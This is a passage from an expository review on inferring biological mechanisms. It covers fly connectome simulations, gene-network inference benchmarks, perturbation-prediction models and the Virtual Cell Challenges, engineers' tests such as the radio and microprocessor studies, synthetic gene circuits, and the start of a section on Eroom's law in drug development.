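They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make real flies extend the proboscis when activated. It predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 did too. The model's accuracy was about 95%, but always predicting no extension would have scored 87%, because only 14 types caused extension. Finding 10 of those 14 is more impressive than the overall accuracy. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, the model was right 91% of the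 time, or 84% without this experiment.

Some of the predictions were surprising. The model predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both predictions, although biologists had thought these neurons attract flies to weak salt. The model also predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would fail to activate a grooming neuron despite 78 direct synapses onto it, while another group with 103 synapses would succeed. This was also correct, though someone who looked only at the direct connections would probably have expected both groups to activate the neuron.

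The model missed the effect of a neuron called Phantom, perhaps because Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Neurons in the model start out silent, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expected the model to do badly wherever neuropeptides are important, and cited the worm results as evidence.

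The fly and worm results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond or a movement would occur, in well-studied circuits that run from the senses to the muscles. They did not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron would respond to every other, across most of the worm's head. A fly model might also fail that test. The worm simulation did have some success at separating strong responses from weak ones.

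Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added a different kind of information, the circuit's function. Their model covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share their properties, which leaves 734 unknown numbers. They set these numbers by training the model to work out the direction and speed of movement in film clips, using the same kind of method as for artificial neural networks, rather than by fitting the model to recordings from flies.

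They trained 50 models with the same wiring and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction of these ten was correct for each of 32 cell types on whether it responds more to light or to dark. The models also identified T4 and T5, the cells that detect motion.

Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the responses to light and dark, but did badly on the direction of motion. Models trained on the same task but given only a rough diagram of which cell types connect to which also did badly.

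Even together, wiring and training did not determine how the circuit works. The 50 models disagreed about a type of T4 cell that responds to upward motion in real flies. In some models it responded to upward motion, in some to downward motion, and in others to neither. The models with the correct answer did best at the training task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 for those with the opposite answer. A recording from that cell type would show which models to keep, and those models also make correct predictions about two of the cell types that feed into it.

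Lappalainen and colleagues think their approach works best when each neuron connects to only a few others, because there are fewer unknown connection strengths to estimate. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, by trying to reconstruct each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The correlation between the real and reconstructed activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When they also had rough measurements of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases.

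In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed that a network's connections and task are not enough to predict its activity if the properties of the individual neurons are unknown. Networks with the same connections can perform the same task with quite different activity. But adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons was often enough to predict the activity of the rest. A connectome may therefore be most useful for reducing the number of neurons that researchers have to record.

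Researchers still disagree about what the fly's wiring implies for the brain as a whole. Some have pointed out that short paths link almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) models the activity mathematically and finds many small groups of neurons that work largely independently. It concludes that researchers will have to stimulate neurons and measure the effects to find out how far signals travel. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the wiring to predict that six types of neuron help flies see shapes, and leaves the prediction for others to test.

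## Inferring gene networks from large datasets

The fly models started from a wiring diagram. Biologists have no such diagram for most gene regulatory networks, so they have tried to infer which genes regulate which from the measured expression levels of thousands of genes in many samples. This is an inverse problem, and a reliable method for solving it would spare biologists from studying every gene as thoroughly as they studied the lac operon.

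### Why expression data are not enough

In a network of 5,000 genes, each gene could regulate 4,999 others, so there are about 25 million possible links. Biologists usually have only hundreds of samples. One widely used collection for *E. coli* covers 4,511 genes and 805 samples, according to *Harnessing Diversity towards the Reconstructing of Large Scale Gene Regulatory Networks*. If the expression of one gene is a weighted sum of the expression of all the others, there are 4,510 unknown weights and only 805 equations, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly.

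Biologists can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that only transcription factors regulate genes. *E. coli* has about 300 of them, which leaves roughly 300 unknown weights for each gene. That is fewer than the number of samples, but many samples come from similar conditions and add little information. The levels of transcription factors also tend to rise and fall together, and their effects may not simply add up. Allowing each pair to have a joint effect adds almost 45,000 unknowns per gene.

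Even with unlimited samples, correlations would not always be enough to identify a network, because different networks can produce the same correlations. Suppose that gene A activates B and B activates C, with a correlation of 0.8 between A and B and between B and C. In the simplest linear model, the correlation between A and C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although A does not act on C directly. All three correlations would be unchanged if C activated B and B activated A, or if B activated both A and C.

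One gene may regulate another without their RNA levels being correlated. The lac operon, whose regulation biologists already understand, is an example. Lactose changes the lac repressor's shape, not its amount, so RNA measurements give little sign that the repressor controls the operon. They do show the RNA levels of the operon's three genes rising and falling together, although none of the genes' proteins acts directly on the other two genes.

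### Mutual information and regression trees

ARACNE, a method from Andrea Califano's group, tries to remove indirect links. It starts by calculating the mutual information between every pair of genes:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that the two genes have levels x and y in the same sample, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities for each gene alone. The result is zero if the genes are independent. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also detects nonlinear relationships.

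ARACNE discards pairs of genes whose mutual information falls below a threshold, then removes the weakest side of every remaining triangle of genes. It does this because, if A affects C only through B, the mutual information between A and C cannot exceed that between A and B or between B and C. In the example above, if the expression levels follow a normal distribution, the mutual information is 0.74 bits for A and B, 0.74 for B and C, and 0.38 for A and C, so ARACNE correctly removes the link between A and C.

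*minet*, which describes a software package that includes ARACNE, states that the method is guaranteed to work only if the network contains no closed loops, genes interact only in pairs, and the mutual information is exact. Feed-forward loops break the first condition because their three real links form a triangle, and ARACNE may delete one of them. Users can set a tolerance so that ARACNE removes a link only if it is clearly the weakest, but this also lets some false links survive.

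Noise can also cause ARACNE to make errors. If nearly half of the variation in the measurements of B is noise, B's correlations with A and C fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The correlation between A and C stays at 0.64, so their indirect link now looks stronger than the two direct ones.

*Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods* (Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues, 2010) presents GENIE3, which takes each gene in turn as a target and builds many decision trees to predict its expression from that of the other genes. A tree divides the samples by whether some gene's expression is above or below a certain level, divides each group again using another gene, and so on. At each step it chooses the division that makes the target's expression most uniform within the groups.

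Suppose the target's level is 2 in half of the samples and 8 in the other half, a variance of 9. If dividing the samples by the level of gene A separates the two halves perfectly, the variance within each group falls to zero, and GENIE3 credits A with the whole reduction. It averages these credits over all the trees to rank every possible link. Trees can capture combined effects, such as when a gene responds only if two transcription factors are both present. But GENIE3 assumes that the genes that best predict a target are its direct regulators, and as the example of A, B and C shows, a good predictor may be another target of the same regulator.

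### The DREAM5 challenge

Researchers could not easily compare such methods, because each group chose its own test data. In 2006 Califano, Gustavo Stolovitzky and Don Monroe started DREAM, a series of open competitions. The network inference challenge of DREAM5, held in 2010, used data from *E. coli*, yeast and a simulated network of 1,643 genes. The organisers hid the names of the genes so that entrants could not look up the answers. Each entrant submitted a list of up to 100,000 links in order of confidence, and the organisers compared these with links already known from experiments. Daniel Marbach and colleagues published the results for 35 methods in 2012.

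A common score for such lists is the chance that a randomly chosen real link ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect list scores 1. *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks* reports these scores for three methods, including PORTIA, which appeared about a decade after the challenge:

| Method | Simulated network | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
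| ARACNE (a later version) | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GENIE3 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| PORTIA | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

GENIE3 was among the best methods in the challenge, but in yeast it did hardly better than guessing. One likely reason is that yeast controls many of its transcription factors after making them, so their RNA levels are only weakly related to their activity. The simulated data lacked this complication, and a method's results on them were a poor predictor of how well it would do on cells.

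No method was best on every data set, but Marbach and colleagues got consistently good results by averaging each link's rank across all the methods. Each method makes its own kinds of mistakes, so a false link that ranks high in one list will probably rank lower in others, while many real links rank fairly high in most of them. In an earlier DREAM competition, pooled predictions had already matched the best individual entries even when the pool included poor ones, according to *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks*.

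Pooling cannot correct mistakes that all the methods share. *ComHub* used the pooled DREAM5 entries to estimate how many genes each transcription factor regulates. The correlation between the estimates and the known numbers was 0.71 for the simulated network but only 0.38 for *E. coli*.

Marbach and colleagues also used the pooled list to build a network of about 1,700 links in *E. coli*, and estimated that about half were correct. They tested 53 new links in the laboratory and found support for 23. This success rate makes the network useful for choosing experiments, because a link picked at random would almost certainly be false. The tests also suggest that some of the links scored as false were probably real but undiscovered.

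### More samples from single cells

Newer instruments measure the RNA in individual cells, so one experiment can supply thousands of samples. In 2020, Aditya Pratapa and colleagues published BEELINE, a benchmark of 12 methods for inferring networks from this kind of data. They tested the methods on simulated networks, small networks that biologists had worked out from the literature, and seven real data sets from human and mouse cells. The methods were moderately accurate at best. They did better on simulated networks than on those from the literature, and on real cells many did little better than guessing.

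Single-cell data are very noisy. The instruments miss many RNA molecules, so a gene that the cell expresses may appear off. *Approaches for Benchmarking Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Methods* describes another comparison, of 15 methods on 139 simulated data sets, in which the inferred networks were inconsistent and sensitive to technical noise.

What counts as the right answer for real cells is also unclear. BEELINE compares each result with several reference networks. One records where transcription factors bind DNA in the same or a similar type of cell, although binding does not always change expression. Another, according to *PSGRN*, includes functional relationships between genes that need not involve transcription. A low score may therefore be due to a poor reference, a poor method or both. Researchers still rely on the seven data sets, and *IAGRN*, from August 2026, tests a new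 neural network on them.

### Disabling genes one at a time

Jacob and Monod found the lac repressor by studying mutants that lacked it, not by looking for correlations. Perturb-seq, a method from 2016, applies the same logic to thousands of genes at once. Researchers make a mixture of short RNA guides, each matching one gene, and deliver them so that most cells receive just one. In the version called CRISPR interference, the guide leads a protein to the matching gene, where the protein blocks transcription. They then sequence the RNA in each cell to see which guide the cell received and how the expression of all its other genes changed.

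In 2022 Joseph Replogle and colleagues published a screen of this kind covering nearly 10,000 genes and more than 2.5 million human cells. Genes that work together often had similar effects when disabled, which gave clues to the functions of genes that biologists knew little about. Disabling one such gene, C7orf26, had much the same effect as disabling parts of the Integrator, a group of proteins that processes RNA. Biochemical experiments confirmed that the gene's protein belongs to this group.

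Perturbing a gene shows the direction of a link, but not whether the link is direct. If gene A activates B and B activates C, disabling A also changes C. The result would look much the same if A also acted on C directly, and researchers would have to hold B fixed to tell the difference. *Ensemble Inference and Inferability of Gene Regulatory Networks* examined the known parts of the *E. coli* and yeast networks, with 3,758 and 12,873 links, and found that even error-free perturbation data would not be enough to recover either one completely.

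CausalBench, which Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares inference methods on Replogle's data. Nobody knows the complete network in these cells, so one of its main tests is whether disabling a supposed regulator changes the expression of its supposed target. This test cannot show that the link between them is direct. In the first results, methods that used the perturbations did no better than methods that ignored them, even though using perturbations gives a large advantage on simulated data. This was partly because many of the methods could not handle so many genes. Entrants in a later competition made better use of the perturbations.

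### Deep learning against simple baselines

Many researchers now try to predict the effect of a perturbation without working out the network first. The roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes form about 200 million pairs, too many to test in every type of cell. Several groups have built foundation models for this purpose. These are large neural networks trained on the gene expression of millions of cells, as language models are trained on text, and then adapted to particular tasks.

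Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. They used an experiment that had increased the expression of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The baseline simply added the two separate effects:

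y_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y is the logarithm of a gene's expression, and y₀ is its value in untreated cells. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values, so if one perturbation doubles a gene's expression and the other triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase. Every model had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

The formula cannot predict interactions, where the joint effect differs from the sum of the individual effects. Interactions occurred in about 4% of cases, and finding them is one of the main reasons to use a more complicated model. None of the models identified them more accurately than a baseline that predicted no change from untreated cells. For most genes, three of the models gave almost the same prediction whatever the perturbation was.

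Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested the models on genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None of the deep learning models consistently did better than predicting the average response to the training perturbations. A linear model did best when it used perturbation data from another type of cell. Training on large collections of unperturbed cells helped only slightly. The study used only four data sets, but others have reached similar conclusions, including Wong, Hill and Moccia of the drug company Pfizer in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025).

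### Were the metrics at fault?

Some researchers replied that the usual metrics fail to show what the models have learned. In 2025, Henry Miller and colleagues argued that deep learning models do beat uninformative baselines on properly calibrated metrics, meaning those that clearly distinguish a repeat of the experiment from an uninformative prediction.

An invented example shows how a score can mislead. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and noise adds a typical error of 0.3 to every measurement. Even a perfect prediction then has a total squared error of about 1,000 × 0.3² = 90. Predicting no change adds 20, for a total of about 110. A model that gets the 20 affected genes exactly right, but is typically wrong by 0.2 on the other 980, has a total of about 129. The model scores worse than predicting no change, although only the model would help a biologist.

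This cannot fully explain the results of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, who reached the same overall conclusion when they scored only the genes that changed most. Scores can also make models look better than they are. Many perturbations share some effects, perhaps because they put cells under stress or slow their growth, and a model can score well by predicting these alone. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established models on ten data sets, and proposed scoring methods that discount the shared effects. An April 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the dispute unresolved and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

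### The Virtual Cell Challenges

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set up a public competition to measure progress on "virtual cells", meaning models that predict how a cell's gene expression will respond to a change. Unlike the minimal-cell model, they don't simulate the cell's chemistry. For the 2025 challenge, the institute disabled 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released part of the data, and asked entrants to predict the rest. More than 300 teams made final submissions.

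Teams soon learned to exploit the scoring. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* explains that almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams ignored average error. Another metric, for how well a model told perturbations apart, gave higher scores to predictions that exaggerated the size of every effect. The winners, from the company BioMap, combined deep learning with simple statistics such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. The model that came 14th trained in minutes, according to pablormier's *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*. The institute concluded that models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines.

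The 2026 challenge was harder because entrants had to predict the effects of disabling 300 genes in cell types for which they had only unperturbed data. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a broader set of six metrics. Entrants could train on any other data, and earlier experiments had disabled nearly all of the 300 genes in other cells.

The sequencing company Illumina won the Arc virtual cell competition in November with a score of 0.44, ahead of 0.33 for second place, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The top five teams all started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells. Illumina had a large private collection of perturbation data. The second-place team, two independent researchers, combined 222 public data sets and used no foundation model. The drug company Xaira, which came third, used a foundation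 model but corrected its output with earlier experiments.

The institute's analysis shows that the leading models had learned what cells have in common much better than how they differ. When the same gene was disabled in different types of cell, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the models' predictions had similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. Disabling a gene typically changed the expression of 22 to 44 others significantly, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said that the models did not yet add much to a direct measurement from another type of cell.

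Funders have responded by paying for more data. In October 2026 the research organisation Biohub and its partners committed $1.8 billion to data, computing and instruments for predictive models of biology, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026).

*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, published 1 December 2026) presents a foundation model that does beat the average response. CellGemma is a language model trained on data from 564 million cells, then on experiments with nearly 16,000 genetic, chemical and other perturbations. It predicts only how a response differs from the average, so learning the shared effects doesn't raise its score. Because repeated experiments never agree perfectly, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the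 achievable signal each method recovered. Over 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49%, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

They also used CellGemma to choose experiments. Some cancer treatments use immune cells engineered to attack cells that carry a particular protein on their surface, and these treatments fail if the cancer cells carry too little of it. CellGemma screened 15,000 compounds for ones that might make thyroid cancer cells produce more of one such protein. In the laboratory, some of the compounds it selected raised the amount of the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cancer cell lines.

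## Engineers' tests of biological explanation

Biologists cannot fully check the gene networks they infer, because they have no known correct network to compare them with. Some researchers have therefore tried biologists' methods on machines that engineers understand completely. Others have built new gene circuits from known parts, to test whether biologists understand the parts well enough to predict what they will do together.

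### The broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, but the subject seemed to grow more confusing as the facts accumulated. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik 2002), he recalled a teacher's advice to test a method on a problem with a known solution. He imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly as many as the molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway.

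His biologists buy many identical working radios, open them and classify the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot metal particles at the radios and look for damage that stops the music. Someone finds that the radio needs a long extendable object, and names it the Most Important Component. Another laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite object instead. They argue until a third researcher discovers a switch that determines which object matters. Anyone who knows radios would recognise the objects as aerials for different wavebands, but the biologists have learned only what happens when each part is missing. The neuroscientist Charles Gross told students a similar story, according to *What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind*. In his version, researchers pull out a part, hear the radio whine, and call the part "the whine center".

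Lazebnik's catalogue of parts would sometimes be enough for a repair. A burnt-out component looks different from a healthy one, and the biologists could replace it. They would have much more trouble if a tunable component were set wrongly, because its appearance and connections would be normal. A simple radio selects a station with a coil and a capacitor, which together respond most strongly at the frequency

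f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L and C measure the coil's inductance and the capacitor's capacitance. With typical values of 250 microhenries and 100 picofarads, f is about 1,007 kilohertz. If the capacitance drifts up by 20%, f falls to about 919 kilohertz. Medium-wave stations are 9 or 10 kilohertz apart, so the radio is now tuned to the wrong part of the dial, although every part is present and properly connected.

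Lazebnik thought engineers could fix the radio because they have a better language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the important values of each component, so any engineer can read it and calculate from it. Biologists drew a favourite protein in the middle of a page, with arrows to everything else. He wanted them to learn a formal, quantitative language as part of their basic training. Some objected that cells are too complex for this, and he replied that a method which fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. Others said biologists did not know enough yet, and he answered that a formal description would show them what to measure.

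Lazebnik's radio thought experiment understates how much biologists can learn by removing parts. Jacob and Monod worked out much of the lac operon from broken genes because they combined the mutations in ways that distinguished between specific hypotheses. The later formula for repression is closer to the formal, quantitative language Lazebnik wanted. Besides their language, engineers have the advantage that a resistor behaves in much the same way in any circuit, and the thought experiment could not show whether the same is true of genes in different contexts.

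### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a similar test on a real machine in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple computers and, in a nearly identical version, Atari games. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope, traced its 3,510 switching transistors and written a simulator that reproduces the state of every one. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

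Engineers explain this chip as a hierarchy. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. Small stores called registers hold the numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds them. That unit is built from one-bit adders, the adders from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead towards this description.

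They started with the wiring. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they had already used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. Computer architects could recognise the types, such as transistors that store a value. But all these transistors are physically the same, and sorting them into types did not show how the chip computes.

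Next they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". The results would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

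Neuroscientists often plot a tuning curve, which shows how a neuron's firing rate depends on some feature of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared every transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning, but none of the five they displayed is directly related to brightness. The tuning probably arises because different stages of a game use different circuits and different colours.

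They also looked at correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet large groups switched together far more often than independent transistors would. These facts are compatible. If N units each switch on with probability p, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the number that switch on together is

N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

With 64 units and a correlation of 0.05, the expression in square brackets is about 4.2, so the variance of the total is about four times what it would be if the units were independent. Recordings from real neurons also combine weak pairwise correlation with strong overall correlation. Neuroscientists have taken this as a clue to how neurons interact, but a chip made of simple switches produces the same combination.

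Averaging the activity in each region gave rhythms that resembled brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another's future activity. This method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

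Finally, Jonas and Kording applied dimensionality reduction, which summarises many signals with a few. Their method approximates the table of all transistor activity, X, as a product WH, where H contains six patterns over time and W shows how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. Some patterns closely matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but they recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals they already knew, a comparison nobody can make with a brain. Neither signal explains how the chip adds two numbers.

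### Was the test fair?

Some neuroscientists at an early presentation said that they had had the same idea years before, while others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains are variable, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. The chip has none of these features, and a small team designed it to run any program.

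These differences matter more for some methods than for others. Spare circuits change what happens after damage, so the chip is a poor guide to how often a brain lesion will stop a behaviour. The tuning curves were misleading because, in any system, two things can vary together when a third affects both. Jonas and Kording also point out that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it is small and perfectly predictable and they could measure everything in it.

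The choice of behaviours is a more serious problem, and Jonas and Kording concede much of this criticism. Starting up a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If they had made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition, lesions would have identified the circuits for it much more clearly. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* treats the study as an example of how researchers overgeneralise from the few conditions they test. But neuroscientists can rarely make an animal perform just one mental operation.

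In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster of Stanford proposes a better experiment, in which researchers control the inputs of a few transistors and record the output, then move up to larger circuits. A one-bit adder has three inputs, so eight trials would reveal everything it does. But the researchers would have to know which transistors form a unit. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ ways to choose ten transistors out of 3,510, so they would need the wiring diagram to narrow down the choices. Benster adds that nobody knows whether the brain divides into such units.

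Biologists outside neuroscience have also taken the result seriously. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell research, describes the study of gene regulation as being in a similar situation, with many insights but often no satisfying account of the mechanism.

### Later attempts to pass

Jonas and Kording had no score for understanding, and judged their results against what a student of computer engineering learns. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, turned Lazebnik's idea of fixing the radio into a formal test. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to name the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some other desired way, using a short program, which rules out trying every change on a full simulation. Gurushankar and Grover proved that, under certain assumptions, no single procedure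 can pass this test for every possible system. Particular circuits may still be solvable, and they give solutions for several small ones.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Grace Lindsay (2022) argues that artificial networks are a better test case than a chip because they share more with brains, and researchers can measure and alter them just as freely. She also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, since testers who know the answer may steer towards it and give the method the credit. With a trained network, testers can use the method to form a hypothesis, then check it with new experiments.

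The 6502 returned in 2026 as one of ten systems in a benchmark. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, gave more than 30 measures a correct explanation of each system and some deliberately broken ones, and checked which measures could tell them apart. For the chip, one explanation was the description in terms of machine instructions, and the detailed system was the transistors. Their own measure, simplified, is

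error = average difference between H(t(s)) and t(D(s))

Here *s* is a state that the experimenter has set in the detailed system, and *t* translates detailed states into the terms of the explanation. D runs the detailed system and H runs the explanation. If the explanation is right, translating *s* and then running H gives the same result as running D from *s* and then translating.

Measures that only compared normal behaviour could not reliably detect the broken explanations. The successful measures changed the system's internal state, and to catch every kind of error they also had to disturb the parts the explanation treated as irrelevant. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but if an explanation fails in only 1% of cases, an experimenter needs about 300 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

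This is progress on checking explanations. Jonas and Kording had tried to find an explanation from the data, but Méloux and colleagues supplied the explanations themselves.

### Building gene circuits

Building a circuit that does what its designer predicted is a stricter test of understanding than explaining an existing one. An explanation of a natural circuit may seem to work because unnoticed parts make up for its mistakes. A designer has to specify everything that matters, except what the host cell provides.

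Two groups published influential examples in January 2000, both in *E. coli*. Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built a toggle switch from two genes whose proteins repress each other. Let *u* and *v* be the amounts of the two proteins, in units such that one unit of either halves production of the other. In the symmetrical case,

du/dt = a/(1 + vⁿ) − u

dv/dt = a/(1 + uⁿ) − v

where *a* is the maximum rate of production and *n* describes how sharply repression sets in. If *n* is 1, the only steady state has equal amounts of both proteins, and the cell cannot remember anything. If *n* is 2 and *a* is greater than 2, there are also two stable states in which *u* + *v* = *a* and *uv* = 1. With *a* = 10, one protein settles at 9.9 and the other at 0.1, and the cell stays in whichever state it was last pushed into.

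According to the model, therefore, the designers should look for strong promoters and sharp repression, and balance the two sides. They built six versions, and five could stay in either state after the chemical or heat signal that set it was removed.

Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler connected three repressors in a ring, so that each one shut off the next. Their model predicted that the levels of all three could rise and fall indefinitely. The circuit, which they called the repressilator, oscillated with a period of about two and a half hours, but only in about 40% of cells, and sister cells soon drifted out of step. Their model correctly identified conditions for oscillation but did not predict how irregular it would be. In 2016 Johan Paulsson's group made the oscillations far more regular by removing some features of the original design that added noise and giving the cell decoy binding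 sites to soak up small numbers of one repressor.

Both circuits took a lot of manual work. Christopher Voigt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its collaborators automated the process with Cello, a program that converts a description of the desired logic into a DNA sequence. It builds circuits from gates in which an input signal causes the cell to make a repressor, and the repressor shuts off the output. A gate's output is roughly proportional to

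1 / (1 + (x/K)ⁿ)

where *x* is the input and K is the input that halves the output. Cello has to choose gates that suit each other. Suppose that one gate's output is 0.1 when off and 2 when on, and that *n* is 2. If it feeds a gate with K = 0.5, the second gate's output falls from 96% of its maximum to 6%, which is a clear signal. If K is 5, it falls only from 100% to 86%, and the circuit fails even though both gates work properly.

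Nielsen, Der and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic circuit design automation*, report that 45 of 60 circuits worked correctly and that 92% of output states were as predicted. According to NIST, the US standards institute that took part, many of the circuits sensed conditions such as oxygen or glucose levels, and one ranked three inputs by priority. A circuit with three inputs has eight states. If errors had occurred independently in 8% of states, about half of such circuits would have been right in all eight (0.92⁸ is 0.51). The actual success rate was 75%, so the errors were concentrated in a minority of designs.

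Gates could also behave differently when their neighbours changed, so the group had to solve that problem first. EpiGenie's *Cello an automated composer for gene circuits* describes the remedies. The beginning of a gene's messenger RNA depended on its promoter, so the designers added RNA sequences that cut themselves and leave a standard beginning. They put a standard 15 bases in front of each promoter to shield it from the preceding DNA. They also avoided repeating sequences, because bacteria can recombine matching stretches of DNA and lose whatever lies between them. Even then, Cello could design only circuits with steady inputs and outputs, which excludes oscillators like the repressilator.

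Voigt's group had to make genes behave like the standard parts that Lazebnik's engineers could rely on. The resulting DNA is highly repetitive and modular, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as "in stark contrast" to natural gene regulation. Cello's success is therefore good evidence that biologists understand these gates, but much weaker evidence that they understand evolved networks. Engineers have since designed circuits for more complex cells. Nanowerk's *New technology enables predictive design of engineered human cells* reports that one group's model-based designs worked in human cells at the first attempt.

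People can also change organisms successfully without understanding them. In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, a reply to Lazebnik, Kamoun (2017) argues that biologists can edit genomes much as programmers hack software, without deep knowledge of the whole system. A working organism is therefore evidence of understanding only if its designer predicted the result rather than trying variants until one worked. Cello meets this condition better than most projects because its designers published their failures along with their successes.

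### What a pass or a failure is worth

When a method fails on a system with a known answer, its users have a reason to distrust its results on systems where the answer is unknown. They can defend the method by showing that the test violated an assumption that holds in the systems they study, as Sejnowski tried to do for the brain. It isn't enough that the results look plausible, because the chip's tuning curves and rhythms did too.

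A pass is harder to generalize to a new system. It shows that the method can work, but the test system may lack the features that cause problems elsewhere. GENIE3, for example, did far better on the simulated network in the DREAM5 challenge than on yeast.

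## Eroom's law and the payoff from knowing the target

Developing a drug is a harder test of control than building a gene circuit in a bacterium, because a drug has to change one process in a human body, produce the intended benefit and leave nearly everything else alone. Molecular biologists have identified thousands of proteins that drugs might act on, yet new drugs became more expensive to find for sixty years. If this knowledge brought control, one might expect the cost to have fallen.

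### A hundredfold decline

In 2012 Jack Scannell, Alex Blanckley, Helen Boldon and Brian Warrington counted how many new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on research and development. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes the opposite trend in computer chips.

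If N₀ is the number of drugs per billion dollars in 1950, the number *t* years later is

N = N₀ × 2^(−t/9)

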